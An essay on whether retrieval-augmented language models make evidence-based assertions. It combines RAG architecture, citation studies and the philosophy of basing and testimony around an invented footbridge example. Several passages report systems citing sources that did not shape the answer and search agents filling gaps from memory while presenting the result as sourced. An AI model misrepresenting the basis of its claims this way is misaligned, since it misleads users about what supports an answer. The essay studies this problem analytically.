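# Whether retrieval augmentation turns language model claims into evidence-based assertions

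## How retrieval augmentation works and what is in question

Retrieval augmentation gives a language model documents to read when someone asks it a question. A search fetches the documents, and the model usually cites them in its answer. Without retrieval, a model can answer only from its weights, the numbers that determine which text it produces next. Those weights stop changing when training ends, so the model has no information about last week's events or a company's private files, and it sometimes produces fluent falsehoods. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave the technique its name, often shortened to RAG.

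The citations make such answers look as if someone has checked them. It is harder to settle whether they actually support the claims, as an invented example shows. A user asks when the Marren footbridge opened. It opened in 1934, and a clerk's entry in the council archive gives that year. However, a reporter wrote in the local newspaper that it opened in 1931, and a blogger copied that year from the newspaper. Without any documents, the model would answer 1931.

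The model can draw on its memory and on the passages when it answers. Its memory is what it can state from its weights alone, which the technical literature calls parametric knowledge. The passages are the pieces of text that the system retrieves and gives to the model. In the footbridge case, the memory is wrong, and so are two of the three passages, one of which is a copy of the other.

### From the question to the cited answer

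Before anyone asks a question, software cuts a collection of documents into short pieces, and a neural network called an encoder turns each piece into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its content. Lewis and colleagues cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million pieces of 100 words each.

In the 2020 design, a second encoder turns the question into a vector, which serves as the query. In current products, the model usually writes the queries in ordinary words. According to Google's documentation, its Gemini models first determine whether a search would improve the answer, then generate one or more queries and run them.

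Next, the system scores each piece against the query and keeps the few that score highest. Lewis and colleagues trained their models with five or ten pieces. The system then adds these pieces and the user's question to the prompt, the text that the model processes before it writes. For the footbridge, the prompt would hold the newspaper article, the blog post and the archive entry. The model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the whole prompt and the answer so far.

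*Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025), a survey of 134 papers, points out that standard RAG does not by itself support attribution, so developers have to add a mechanism for it. Google's version returns the answer with annotations, each of which gives the start and end positions of a stretch of text and a web address for it. In Google's sample output, the sentence reporting that Spain beat England in the final of Euro 2024 is linked to an Al Jazeera page. The annotation does not record whether that page contributed to the sentence.

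Newer versions of Anthropic's web search tool let its model Claude write and run code that filters the search results before they reach the prompt, according to Anthropic's *Web search tool*. A page that the search finds may therefore never become a passage in the prompt. When developers supply their own documents, each citation carries the source and title that the developer attached, according to Anthropic's *Search results*. If a developer labels the blog post "Marren town history", the user will see that label.

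### The 2020 formula

Lewis and colleagues wrote the whole process as one probability. With $x$ for the question, $y$ for an answer and $z$ for a passage, it is

$$p(y \mid x) \;\approx\; \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{top-}k} p_\eta(z \mid x)\; p_\theta(y \mid x, z)$$

The first factor is the retriever's probability for the passage, given the question. It is proportional to $\exp(\mathbf{d}(z)^\top \mathbf{q}(x))$, where $\mathbf{d}(z)$ and $\mathbf{q}(x)$ are the vectors of the passage and the question, so it rises steeply as the two vectors match more closely. The second factor is the generator's probability of writing this answer, given the question and this passage alone. The model multiplies the two factors for each of the top $k$ passages and adds up the results.

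Suppose the retriever gives the newspaper article a weight of 0.4, the blog post 0.4 and the archive entry 0.2. Given either the article or the blog post, the generator assigns 1931 a probability of 0.95. Given the archive entry, it assigns 1934 a probability of 0.9 and 1931 the remaining 0.1, because what it learned in training still favors 1931. The weighted total is 0.38 + 0.38 + 0.02 = 0.78 for 1931 and 0.18 for 1934, so the model answers 1931.

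Removing the blog post and rescaling the other two weights to add up to 1 lowers the probability of 1931 to about 0.67, even though the blogger only copied the newspaper and nobody has learned anything new about the bridge. The formula scores each passage separately by its fit to the question. It doesn't account for whether one passage came from another or whether the writer was in a position to know.

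Current systems no longer compute this sum. In 2020 the generator already received each passage joined to the question, but only one passage at a time. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) dates the change to 2021, when a system called FiD joined all the passages so that the generator could draw on several at once. Today's chat models do much the same in a simpler way, with the passages placed in the prompt as text, one after another.

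A model that has the newspaper article and the archive entry in one prompt can at least compare them. However, a researcher can use the 2020 sum to calculate how much each passage contributed to the answer. When all the passages are in one prompt, the network combines them internally and doesn't produce those figures.

### Memory does not drop out

A retrieval-augmented model still relies on its memory when it answers using retrieved text. The subscript $\theta$ in the formula's second factor stands for the generator's weights, which are that memory.

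Lewis and colleagues found evidence that their model also drew on its memory from training. On Natural Questions, a standard test set, it answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. A system that could only copy from the passages would have scored zero on these. They also examined one output, a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway that names two novels. As the model began the title *The Sun Also Rises*, it gave most weight to a passage that mentioned the book. After the first token the weights evened out, which suggests the model no longer needed any particular passage. When the researchers gave the words "The Sun" to a version with no retrieval, it also completed the title, so the passage had prompted the model to name the book and its memory had supplied the rest.

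By contrast, another of their experiments showed that retrieved passages can control a model's answer. They took 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018 and asked the model who held each one, first using a 2016 copy of Wikipedia for retrieval and then a 2018 copy. When the copy matched the year in question, the model was right 70% of the time for 2016 and 68% for 2018. With the wrong year's copy, it was right 12% of the time for the 2016 leaders and 4% for the 2018 leaders, so the passages largely controlled its answers. But the generator was small by present standards, with 400 million parameters, and a larger model has more memorized information that can compete with the passages. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a given sentence from a current system came from the passages or from the model's memory.

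### Three designs

Systems differ in when the search happens and in who or what directs it, and this changes what a citation can mean.

In the oldest-fashioned arrangement the model answers first and finds sources afterwards. Schreieder and colleagues call this post-generation attribution: the system drafts a response, then searches for evidence that fits the draft. With the footbridge, the model would draft "1931" from memory and the system would look for pages to back it up. It would probably find the newspaper article, which does give 1931. The citation would be accurate, and the article would have had no influence on the claim. The archive entry might never come up, since the search already has the wrong year in it. (The label "post-hoc" also covers a different procedure, which *C$^2$-Cite* (2026) describes: tracing a finished answer back to its sources through signals inside the model,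 such as patterns of attention. That at least aims at what produced the answer.)

In the second design, the model reads sources first and cites them as it writes. This is the pipeline described above, with an instruction or some training that makes the model add citations. In the survey by Schreieder and colleagues, 58% of the approaches that use outside sources retrieve before generating, and 18% search after generating. A source that was in the prompt could have influenced the answer, but it may not have.

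Results are mixed on whether systems cite better when they read sources before writing. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared methods that cite while writing with methods that add or check citations after a draft exists. On FEVER, a collection of factual claims for checking, the best method that cited while writing scored 94% for citation correctness but supplied only 27% of the citations it should have. Citing afterwards gave 75% correctness and 74% coverage. On average across all the datasets and methods, human judges found every claim properly supported in 78% of the answers cited afterwards and 69% of those cited during writing. Nearly all the methods ran on one small model, so these figures are a poor guide to how current products perform. The scores also measure only whether a citation fits a claim, so a system can do well on them even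 if the sources it cites did not influence its answer.

The third design is the search agent, a model that decides what to search for, reads the results and searches again before it writes. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, reduce the agent's options to three: search, which returns a ranked list of titles, addresses and short snippets; fetch, which returns the full text of one page; and stop. At each step the agent chooses one based on everything it has done and seen so far. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) finds that such systems, including the research products of OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, increasingly share one loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesizing.

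An agent researching the footbridge might see 1931 in a snippet and stop searching. Or it might notice that the blogger cites the newspaper, look for an older record and open the archive entry. The agent partly determines which passages it ends up with, unlike a model that receives three passages from a fixed pipeline. Agents also still draw on memory. Yu and colleagues describe a typical failure in which an agent without enough evidence for a required part of its report fills the gap from parametric knowledge.

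### What "grounding" covers

Companies often describe retrieval augmentation as grounding. Google calls its feature Grounding with Google Search, and its documentation describes the resulting answers as grounded in the search results. Philosophers use the same word for a different problem.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) distinguishes five senses of "grounding". Epistemic grounding, the relation between linguistic expressions and information stored in a knowledge base, is the sense that fits retrieval. The paper's older example is MYCIN, a medical program that searched a store of facts and rules to suggest diagnoses of blood infections. A language model could have epistemic grounding through a connection to an external database, or through its own weights, if these work as a kind of knowledge base. The first corresponds to retrieved passages and the second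 to the model's memory.

Epistemic grounding does not explain how words get their meaning. The council's archive entry contains the phrase "Marren footbridge", but it can't explain how the model's use of that phrase comes to be about a particular bridge, because the entry also consists of words and raises the same question. Coelho Mollo and Millière explain meaning through referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it represents. The final version of their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions for it: the system's internal states must carry information about the world through suitable causal links, and a history of selection, such as training, must have given them the function of carrying it. They argue that language models can meet both. Rhee (2026) replies in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* that they still treat reference too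 much as a link between one word and one thing, when it depends on patterns of use across whole stretches of discourse.

That dispute can stay open here, because the question of evidence arises on either view. Even if a model's words refer to the bridge, the model may have no good evidence for the year. Someone who thinks the words mean nothing until a reader interprets them can still ask whether the reader has been given a good reason to believe the year is 1934.

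### The question and two answers to it

Suppose, then, that the model writes that the Marren footbridge opened in 1934 and cites the council archive. What has it done?

On one view, the model has made an evidence-based assertion. It presented the year as true because of a record that makes that year probable. Philosophers call this relation between evidence and claim basing, and distinguish it from merely having the evidence at hand. A historian who never saw the bridge open does the same when she reads the clerk's entry and states the year, and we don't usually object that she is only repeating the clerk. If the model also had the newspaper article in its prompt and still answered 1934 because the archive is the better source, the comparison with the historian seems fair.

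The rival view is that the model is a relay, which passes on what a source says without vouching for it. The clerk vouched for 1934, and the model passed the clerk's statement to the user, reworded and with its source labeled. On this view, retrieval makes the model more useful, as a better index makes a library more useful, but any support for the claim and any commitment to its truth come from the clerk.

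Some outputs fit neither description. Suppose the model produces 1931 from memory and cites the newspaper article for it. The claim doesn't rest on the article, so it is not evidence-based in the first view's sense. But the model has not relayed the reporter's statement either, since it would have given the same year even if the reporter had never written the article. To the user, this answer would look the same as one the model had taken from the article.

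## What it takes for a claim to rest on evidence

A model that produces 1931 from memory, with the newspaper article in its prompt, has evidence for the year but does not use it. People do this too, and philosophers have a standard kind of example. In *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification*, Turri describes two jurors at the trial of a Mr. Mansour. Both pay close attention, so both have good reason to think him guilty. Miss Knowit believes he is guilty because of the evidence she heard, but Miss Not believes it because he looks suspicious. Both are right, but only Miss Knowit knows that he is guilty.

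Both jurors have what philosophers call propositional justification, which means having good enough reasons for a claim, whether or not they believe it for those reasons. Only Miss Knowit has doxastic justification, which means believing the claim for good reasons. Turri quotes the philosopher Richard Feldman, who defines a belief as well founded if the person has justification for it and believes it on the basis of evidence that supports it. Miss Not has justification for her belief but does not base it on the evidence that supports it.

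### What makes a reason the basis of a belief

Most philosophers explain basing through causes, according to *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On this view, Miss Knowit's belief rests on the testimony because the testimony produced or sustains it. But a reason can cause a belief in the wrong way. In an example by Alvin Plantinga, someone suddenly sees Sylvia, is startled, drops a cup of tea and scalds a leg. The belief "I see Sylvia" helped cause the belief "my leg hurts", but it is not evidence that the leg hurts. Similarly, suppose the archive entry on the footbridge gives no opening year but carries the shelf mark 1934, and the model copies that number as the year. The answer happens to be correct, and the entry caused it, but the entry is not evidence for it.

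The counterfactual account grew out of a case by Keith Lehrer. A lawyer's client has committed seven murders and is accused of an eighth. The lawyer has absolute faith in fortune-telling cards, and the cards indicate that the client is innocent of the eighth. Later the lawyer works out a complicated argument that shows this, and recognizes that it does. But the lawyer, like everyone else, badly wants to believe that the killer of all eight victims has been found, and only faith in the cards is strong enough to overcome that wish. Lehrer thinks the argument can still give the lawyer knowledge, although the cards alone cause the belief. To accommodate this verdict, Marshall Swain proposed, roughly, that a belief also rests on a reason that would have caused it if the actual cause had been missing.

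Joseph Tolliver replied with the example of a physics student who measures the length of a pendulum and calculates from it how long a swing takes. Her belief about the swing rests on her belief about the length, not the other way round. But she could calculate either from the other, so if she had not measured the length, her belief about the swing would have supported her belief about the length. Swain's account therefore wrongly implies that her belief about the length also rests on her belief about the swing.

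The newspaper article in the prompt is like the lawyer's argument, since it would have led the model to write 1931 if the model's memory hadn't already done so. If Swain is right, the claim may rest on the article, and the citation is appropriate. Alvin Goldman rejects Lehrer's verdict and holds that a lawyer who believes solely because of the cards doesn't know that the client is innocent. Goldman's answer seems better for citations, because a reader takes the citation to mean that the article made a difference, and here the model would have written 1931 even if the article had given 1936.

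On higher-belief accounts, which philosophers call doxastic, my belief rests on a reason if I think the reason is a good one for it. A hard case for these accounts is Ezekiel, a cult member who accepts whatever the cult's leader tells him. The leader tells him that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes. Ezekiel accepts this, but his belief that it is raining does not then start to rest on his belief in God. These accounts also exclude small children, who may lack the concept of evidence and still believe things for reasons. And they would make it very easy for a language model to base a claim on evidence, since it can write that the archive entry supports 1934 simply because it was instructed to give a source for every sentence.

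A belief can be based on good evidence and still be unjustified if the person uses that evidence badly. Turri adds another juror, Miss Improper, who knows that Mansour had a motive and had threatened the victim, that several eyewitnesses place him at the scene, and that his fingerprints were all over the weapon. She concludes from these facts that he is guilty, but she isn't justified in believing it, because she used tea leaves to decide that the facts point to guilt. A model would resemble her if it answered 1934 because of the archive entry, but relied on that entry only because it came last in the prompt.

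### Whether a passage counts as evidence

Feldman and Conee (1985) argue in *Evidentialism* that an attitude toward a proposition (belief, disbelief or suspended judgment) is justified for a person at a time if and only if it fits the evidence the person has at that time. For example, nobody has evidence about whether the number of ducks in the world is even, so everyone should suspend judgment.

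For Feldman and Conee, only the evidence a person has affects whether their belief is justified. They discuss Hilary Kornblith's example of a headstrong young physicist who is so absorbed in his own success that he fails to hear a colleague's devastating objection. Kornblith thinks the physicist's belief in his theory is now unjustified because he behaved irresponsibly. Feldman and Conee answer that if he never noticed the objection, it isn't part of his evidence, and he is as justified as he was before. By the same reasoning, if a search returns only the newspaper article and the blog post, 1931 is the answer that fits the system's evidence, even if one more query would have turned up the archive entry. The search may have been poor, but on this view that is a separate criticism.

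Whether a model can have evidence depends on what having evidence involves. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidentialism*, evidentialists count only information that a person is aware of, knows about or in some sense mentally possesses. A fingerprint on a knife does not justify anyone's belief until somebody has it in mind. If possession requires a mind, and models have none, then a passage in a prompt is not evidence for the model, however useful it is to the user. Other philosophers use "evidence" more loosely. Gardiner (2021), in *Evidence*, lists facts, assertions and objects among the candidates, and describes evidence as what humans, higher animals and perhaps robots use to find their way around.

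If we drop the requirement of a mind, the evidentialists' finer distinctions apply surprisingly well to language models. Some evidentialists count everything stored in a person's memory as evidence, while others count only what the person has in mind at the moment. In the encyclopedia's example, someone learned from a reliable source fifteen years ago that the newscaster Mick Stuppagin usually gets the news wrong, but can't recall it now. Asked today, this person judges Mick reliable because most newscasters are. If stored information counts as evidence, the judgment is unjustified. A model's weights are something like long-term memory, and its prompt is something like what a person has in mind at the moment. The model may have learned in training that the local newspaper often gets dates wrong, and this information may play no part when it answers the question about the bridge. Evidentialists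 would disagree about whether the model then has evidence against 1931.

The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that a person's evidence is everything that person knows and nothing else. Nobody can know a falsehood, so if a newspaper wrongly reports that a bridge opened in 1931, that date is not evidence for anything. But someone can know that the newspaper printed the date, and that fact can be evidence. Retrieved passages likewise supply facts about what certain documents contain. Inferring a fact about the bridge from them is a further step, which is only as reliable as the documents. The theory also implies that a model that knows nothing has no evidence, no matter how many passages are in its prompt.

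A passage can be evidence for the user on any of these theories, at least once the user has read it. It can be evidence for the model if having evidence only requires having information available that can change the answer. If a theory requires a mind or knowledge, the passage can be evidence for the model only if the model meets that requirement.

### The argument in four premises

We can now make the case for treating a cited answer as more than a relayed one. Suppose a model has all three passages in its prompt, answers 1934 and cites the archive.

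1. The passages support the claim.
2. The system makes the claim because of those passages.
3. The system responds to how reliable the passages are, and to defeaters, which are pieces of information that remove or weaken the support.
4. Someone puts the claim forward as true and answers for it.

Therefore, the claim is an evidence-based assertion.

The first two premises are Feldman's definition of a well-founded belief, applied to a claim instead of a belief. The third is needed because of the Miss Improper example. A defeater for the archive entry might be a note in the margin saying that the clerk filled in the register decades later from memory. If the passage included that note, a system that meets the third premise would become less confident that 1934 was correct. The fourth premise is about assertion rather than evidence. A system could meet the first three and still produce text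 that nobody stands behind.

Different objections apply to different premises. If the cited page doesn't contain the claim, or contains it but gives little reason to believe it, the passages don't support the claim. If the model would have written the same thing without the passages, it didn't write it because of them. Someone who complains that models take whatever they read at face value is denying that the system responds to reliability. On the relay view, only the clerk vouches for 1934, so the fourth premise fails unless the user, the developer or the model takes on that role.

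The four premises apply to each claim separately. A model could meet all of them in one sentence, then fill a gap from memory in the next and cite a source that had no influence on what it wrote. Judging retrieval augmentation as a whole would therefore require judging how often its claims meet the premises.

### Basing without beliefs

One objection would defeat the argument at its second premise, without any need to examine citations. Basing is a relation between reasons and beliefs, so a system without beliefs can't base anything on anything. Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026) provide support for this objection in *The Epistemological AI Turn*. They start from the traditional analysis of knowledge as justified true belief. Believing something means assenting to it, they argue, and this takes a mental state, which machines lack. They therefore consider it a category mistake to credit a language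 model with knowledge, and they call its output "knowledgeS", for simulated knowledge. They don't discuss rival theories of knowledge in detail, but they note that reliabilism, which requires only a dependable process, leaves room for machine knowledge.

The best reply is to define basing for a system that has no beliefs in this sense, and then test for it. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) offers a substitute for belief, on which a model believes a proposition if it assigns it high confidence compared with the alternatives. For basing, a good starting point is Kevin McCain's account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. McCain defines causes through interventions. Roughly, one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second, leaving aside any backup causes. A belief then rests on a set of reasons if each is an actual and direct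 cause of it, and if together they would keep it in place with all its other direct causes switched off.

Only the word "belief" in this definition requires a mind. If we replace it with "the claim the model makes", we can test by experiment whether a claim meets the definition. A researcher could change the year in the archive entry to 1937 and ask the question again. If the answer changes to 1937, the entry was a cause. The researcher could then remove the other passages and rename the bridge, so that the model has little else to draw on. If the model still gives the archive's year, the entry is enough by itself. Similarly, for one of their definitions of knowledge, Fierro and colleagues require a researcher to show that the model generated its claim from the text in its input, for example by examining the network's internal workings.

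The experiment can miss a source when a claim has more than one cause. Suppose the newspaper article and the model's memory both give 1931, and either would have been enough to produce the claim. Deleting the article then changes nothing, although the claim may well rest on it. This is also a problem for the dispositional account described in *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017), on which, roughly, a belief rests on a reason if the person would revise or abandon the belief on losing that reason. Indirect causes raise a different problem. If a search agent takes notes on the archive entry and later writes its answer from the notes, McCain would have to conclude that the answer depends on the entry but rests on the notes. Most readers would probably still accept a citation to the entry, so a version for language models should allow for such chains.

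The functional version is also strict enough to exclude thermometers, which we don't credit with evidence even though their readings change with the temperature. A thermometer in direct sunlight reads too high, and information about the sunlight won't correct the reading. A person who learns about the sunlight discounts the reading, and the third premise requires this kind of adjustment.

Krzanowski and Lipińska could accept every result of such experiments and still deny, without contradiction, that a model bases its claims on anything, since by "basing" they would mean something only believers can do. But a user who wants to know whether a model answered 1934 because of the archive entry can find out without first settling whether models have beliefs. The objection rules out basing in the philosophers' original sense but does not refute the functional premise.

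Experts disagree about the larger question of whether models know anything. Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. Asked whether language models know things now, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, while 31% of the computer scientists said no and 34% said yes. Asked whether models could know things in theory, 33% of the philosophers said no and 24% said yes, compared with 21% and 55% of the computer scientists. The rest were undecided or found the questions unclear. So some of the philosophers seem to doubt that the models of 2024 know things without ruling out that a machine could.

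Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions. The researchers asked Llama 3, a small open model, about platypuses. It answered that they are mammals and that they lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. The model didn't know that platypuses are mammals if knowledge requires a belief to be consistent with everything else one believes, but it did if a true belief with a sound explanation is enough, because it could explain correctly why they count as mammals. Of the five definitions in the survey, the philosophers agreed most (62%) with the one that requires a belief to come from intellectual virtue, meaning a process aimed at the truth. Like basing, this requirement concerns how the belief came about.

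A poll of some fifty philosophers can't establish whether current models know anything, and the four-premise argument doesn't depend on whether they do. A historian who repeats a mistake from a good record makes an evidence-based assertion, but doesn't know it to be true because it is false. The poll matters most to someone who accepts Williamson's theory, which implies that a model without knowledge would also have no evidence.

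### Whether confidence follows the evidence

Responding to reliability and defeaters is something researchers can measure. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested whether models become more or less confident when they should. They took their standard from Bayesian epistemology, which treats belief as a degree of probability. With $H$ for a hypothesis, $E$ for the evidence and $\theta$ for background information, evidence confirms a hypothesis if and only if

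$$P(H \mid E, \theta) > P(H \mid \theta)$$

It disconfirms the hypothesis if the probability falls, and it is irrelevant if the probability stays the same.

The researchers asked two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, science, trivia and school mathematics questions. Each question came either alone or with one of several kinds of text, and the models had to state how confident they were in their answers. For GPT-4o on 200 science questions, the averages were as follows.

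| Text given with the question | Stated confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73% |
| The original supporting text | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| About half of its sentences | 94.8% | 82% |
| The original plus sentences contradicting half of it | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| The right answer, reached by guesswork or vague memory | 90.2% | 88% |
| Text that belongs to another question | 86.1% | 70% |
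| Sentences contradicting all of the original | 87.5% | 67.5% |

Good evidence raised both models' confidence on all three sets of questions, as it should. Irrelevant text should have left confidence unchanged, but it lowered GPT-4o's by more than six points. Text from an entirely different field affected the models' confidence less than text from the same field. Adding contradictions to the original text barely changed confidence. This doesn't necessarily mean the models are insensitive to defeaters, because GPT-4o could answer most of these questions from memory and may have had good grounds for ignoring the false sentences.

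The guesswork row is most relevant to the third premise. GPT-4o's share of correct answers rose from 73% to 88% when the text gave the right answer for bad reasons, so it evidently took many answers from that text. Its stated confidence fell slightly, but confidence rose a little on Kim and colleagues' two other measures, which were the probabilities the models assigned to their words and how often they repeated an answer when asked several times. They conclude that the models failed to detect how unreliable the text was.

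When the text contradicted the original throughout, GPT-3.5's confidence on the mathematics questions rose from 74% to 93.1%, while its correct answers fell from 7.8% to 2.3%. But the models reported confidence in whatever answer they gave, so a model that switched to the false answer was no longer rating the same hypothesis. If the false text supported the new answer, a Bayesian would expect higher confidence in it. The experiment can't distinguish a model that ignores counterevidence from one that accepts it and changes its answer.

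A second test varied only the strength of the evidence. Every text contained the correct answer. In some pairs, one version came from an authoritative source and the other from an anonymous post or a private individual. In others, one version reported a controlled experiment and the other what a witness had seen. The models stated higher confidence with the stronger versions ($p = 0.015$), but the probabilities of their words showed no such pattern. The models were more confident with the authoritative source than with the anonymous one, but gave fewer correct answers.

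Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do much better. Kim and colleagues also caution that their results don't settle whether models have beliefs. The test leaves out the hardest part of the footbridge case, which is choosing between an archive and a blog that disagree. The models saw the stronger and weaker texts separately, and both texts gave the same answer.

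## Passing on what a source says and vouching for it

On the relay view, a retrieving model only repeats what somebody else has written, so it is not surprising that GPT-4o took answers from texts where they had been reached by guesswork. Carter and Nickel's *On Testimony and Transmission* describes a similar case. Rupert has laryngitis and can't phone his internet provider, so he writes down questions for his eight-year-old son Ian to ask. Ian repeats the provider's instructions without understanding them, and Rupert gets his connection working.

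Rupert learns something from what Ian tells him. Philosophers call telling people things "testimony" when they consider it as a way for people to gain knowledge, and some would deny that Ian has given any. They can say that he works more like a voice message machine and that his report is hearsay, which Carter and Nickel define as passing on someone's words without taking an independent view of their reliability.

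A retrieving model is arguably in Ian's position, because the clerk recorded the year 1934 and the model added no observation of its own. If the entry had given another year, a model that relied on it would have given that year too. If models have no beliefs, they can't be sincere or insincere, and a model loses nothing when the year is wrong. A user who doubts the answer has to go back to the clerk's entry, because asking the model more questions only produces more text about the entry.

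### Flat and attributed claims

"It opened in 1931" is a flat claim, about the bridge. "The newspaper says it opened in 1931" is an attributed claim, about the newspaper. The attributed claim is true, because the reporter did write that, and the flat claim is false. With $p$ for the flat claim and $S_n(p)$ for "the newspaper says that $p$", neither implies the other:

$$S_n(p) \not\Rightarrow p, \qquad p \not\Rightarrow S_n(p)$$

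Let $q$ be "it opened in 1934". Then $p$ and $q$ can't both be true, but the attributed claims $S_n(p)$ and $S_a(q)$, where $a$ is the archive, are both true. A model that writes both attributed claims makes no mistake, but it doesn't tell the user when the bridge opened.

Combining attributed claims from different sources doesn't produce another attributed claim either. Suppose the clerk's record in the archive dates the bridge to 1934 and the harbor master's log dates the last ferry to 1932. If both are right, people had no way across for about two years. Neither the clerk nor the harbor master said this, so a model can't truthfully attribute it to either of them. If the model writes that there was a gap, it is making a flat claim.

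Most cited sentences state a claim without naming the source, as in "The bridge opened in 1931" followed by a link to the newspaper. Sebastian Kletzl, whose proposal Carter and Nickel discuss, would read such sentences as implicitly attributed claims. A lecturer on Plato's *Parmenides* sometimes says "Parmenides says that p" and sometimes just "p", but she is talking about the dialogue in both cases. By Kletzl's test, if a speaker would point to a text when asked to justify "p", then her "p" means "according to the text, p". On this reading, the model's cited sentence about 1931 is true, and the relay view covers nearly everything a retrieving model writes.

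Carter and Nickel reply that a science class differs from a class on Plato because science students will conclude that p, not that somebody says p, and the teacher knows this and adds no qualification. The same goes for a user who asked when the bridge opened. Kletzl's test also gives the wrong result for a historian who states that the bridge opened in 1934. She would point to the clerk's entry if challenged, but she has still made a claim about the bridge.

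### What theories of testimony require of the speaker

If the model is a relay without beliefs, whether anyone can learn the year from it depends on what justifies a hearer in believing a speaker. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, reductionists set two conditions. The hearer must have positive reasons, not ultimately based on testimony, to think the testimony reliable, and must have no undefeated defeater. Global reductionists want reasons to think that testimony is reliable in general, while local reductionists want reasons to think that this speaker is reliable on this occasion.

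Neither version requires the speaker to believe anything. But a user who relies on a cited answer needs reasons to believe both that the clerk wrote what the model says and that the clerk got the year right. The user can check the first by opening the entry, without taking anyone's word for it. The second requires some grounds for trusting council registers. An old objection to global reductionism also applies here. If I check Alice's word against Bill's, and Bill's against Carly's, I either go round in a circle or never finish. Someone who checks one chatbot by asking another has the same problem.

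Non-reductionists think hearers have a presumptive right to believe what people tell them, unless they have an unanswered reason for doubt. Thomas Reid, in the eighteenth century, based this right on human nature. People tend to tell the truth, tend to believe what they hear, and have some sense of when to distrust a speaker. Training may give models a comparable tendency to tell the truth, but nobody can take that for granted as Reid did for people. So the presumption extends more easily to the clerk than to the model that reports the clerk's entry.

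Critics think non-reductionism makes people gullible. One of their examples is an anonymous blogger on a random website, whom a reader has no particular reason to doubt and no reason to believe. The blogger who dates the footbridge to 1931 fits that description almost exactly.

On the stricter transmission view, a hearer can know something from a speaker's testimony only if the speaker knows it. Its defenders compare testimony with memory, since I can't know something by remembering it if I never knew it before. Most accounts of knowledge require belief, so if models have no beliefs, the transmission view implies that no user can come to know the year on a model's word, however good the archive is.

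Jennifer Lackey's counterexample is Stella, a creationist teacher who admits that her creationism rests on faith and that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against it. Stella thinks she has a duty to teach what the evidence best supports, so she consults reliable sources in the library and tells her fourth-grade class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The children believe her and, it seems, come to know it, although Stella neither knows nor believes it.

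Paul Faulkner answers that somebody further up the chain must know, such as the biologists whose work Stella read. This weaker principle suits the relay view. The clerk knew when the bridge opened, and the knowledge reaches the user through a model that has none. Carter and Nickel then describe a chain in which nobody believes the result. A religious physicist observes a particle whose existence refutes a tenet of his faith. Two colleagues of the same faith repeat the experiment and referee the paper, and Stella teaches the finding to a physics class. None of them believes it, yet the students appear to know it. Tyler Burge's reply to such cases is that the chain as a whole has the knowledge. Carter and Nickel find this dogmatic, since people can also learn from instruments that display readings in ordinary language, and we don't have to credit those instruments with knowledge.

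*Testimony, Transmission, and Safety* (Horvath, 2008) gives a counterexample to even a weaker requirement, that somebody in the chain have access to a source of knowledge other than testimony. Baggio applies the debate to AI and concludes that systems without knowledge can still generate knowledge for their users.

Robert Audi's objection to the teacher cases is more of a problem for retrieval. If Stella would teach whatever her school required, true or false, then her testimony is too unsafe to give the children knowledge. If they have reason to think the school requires only truths, they may know what she teaches, but partly from that reason and not from her testimony alone. The same objection applies to a model that would have written 1931 if the search had missed the archive. Unless the user has some reason to think the search finds good sources, the answer was right by luck. Carter and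 Nickel object that Audi's reasoning would mean almost no classroom learning counts as testimony. They may be right, but a user cares more about whether the search was good than about whether the knowledge is purely testimonial.

Lackey concludes that the reliability of the speaker's statements matters, not the speaker's beliefs. If that is right, a relay without beliefs can pass on knowledge. But Stella did more than relay a claim. She chose her sources, judged what the evidence supported, and endorsed the conclusion in her role as a teacher. Her case therefore undermines a possible argument for the relay view, that a speaker who doesn't believe a claim can't vouch for it. Stella does believe that the evidence favors evolution, though, and a model would need something that serves the same function as that belief.

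### Whether relayed testimony is evidence

Courts restrict hearsay, but a limit on what a court will hear doesn't show that a secondhand report has no bearing on the facts. People sometimes conclude that a model's answer is no evidence of anything because the model only passes on what the clerk wrote, and the hearsay restriction encourages this inference.

Some invented figures make the point. Suppose the clerk's entry would give 1934 with a probability of 0.9 if the bridge opened that year, and 0.05 if it opened in some other year. The entry is then 18 times as likely on the first supposition as on the second. Now add a model that reports "the entry gives 1934" with a probability of 0.95 when it does and 0.02 when it doesn't. The corresponding ratio for the model's report is

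$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.02}{0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.95 \times 0.02} \approx 12.9$$

The relay has weakened the evidence from 18 to about 13, which is still strong. A pure relay's report is evidence about the bridge only because it is evidence about the entry, so it adds nothing for a user who has already read the entry.

Some philosophers deny that even firsthand testimony works as evidence. On the assurance view, the hearer's justification comes at least partly from the speaker's guarantee, which the speaker must intend to give. A model without intentions gives no guarantee, and the clerk was writing for the council, not for a chatbot user ninety years later. But Lackey's example of an eavesdropper suggests that the user loses little without one. If someone overhears your friend telling you that the ice cream shop is open, and knows as much about your friend as you do, they seem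 to have as good a reason to believe it as you have.

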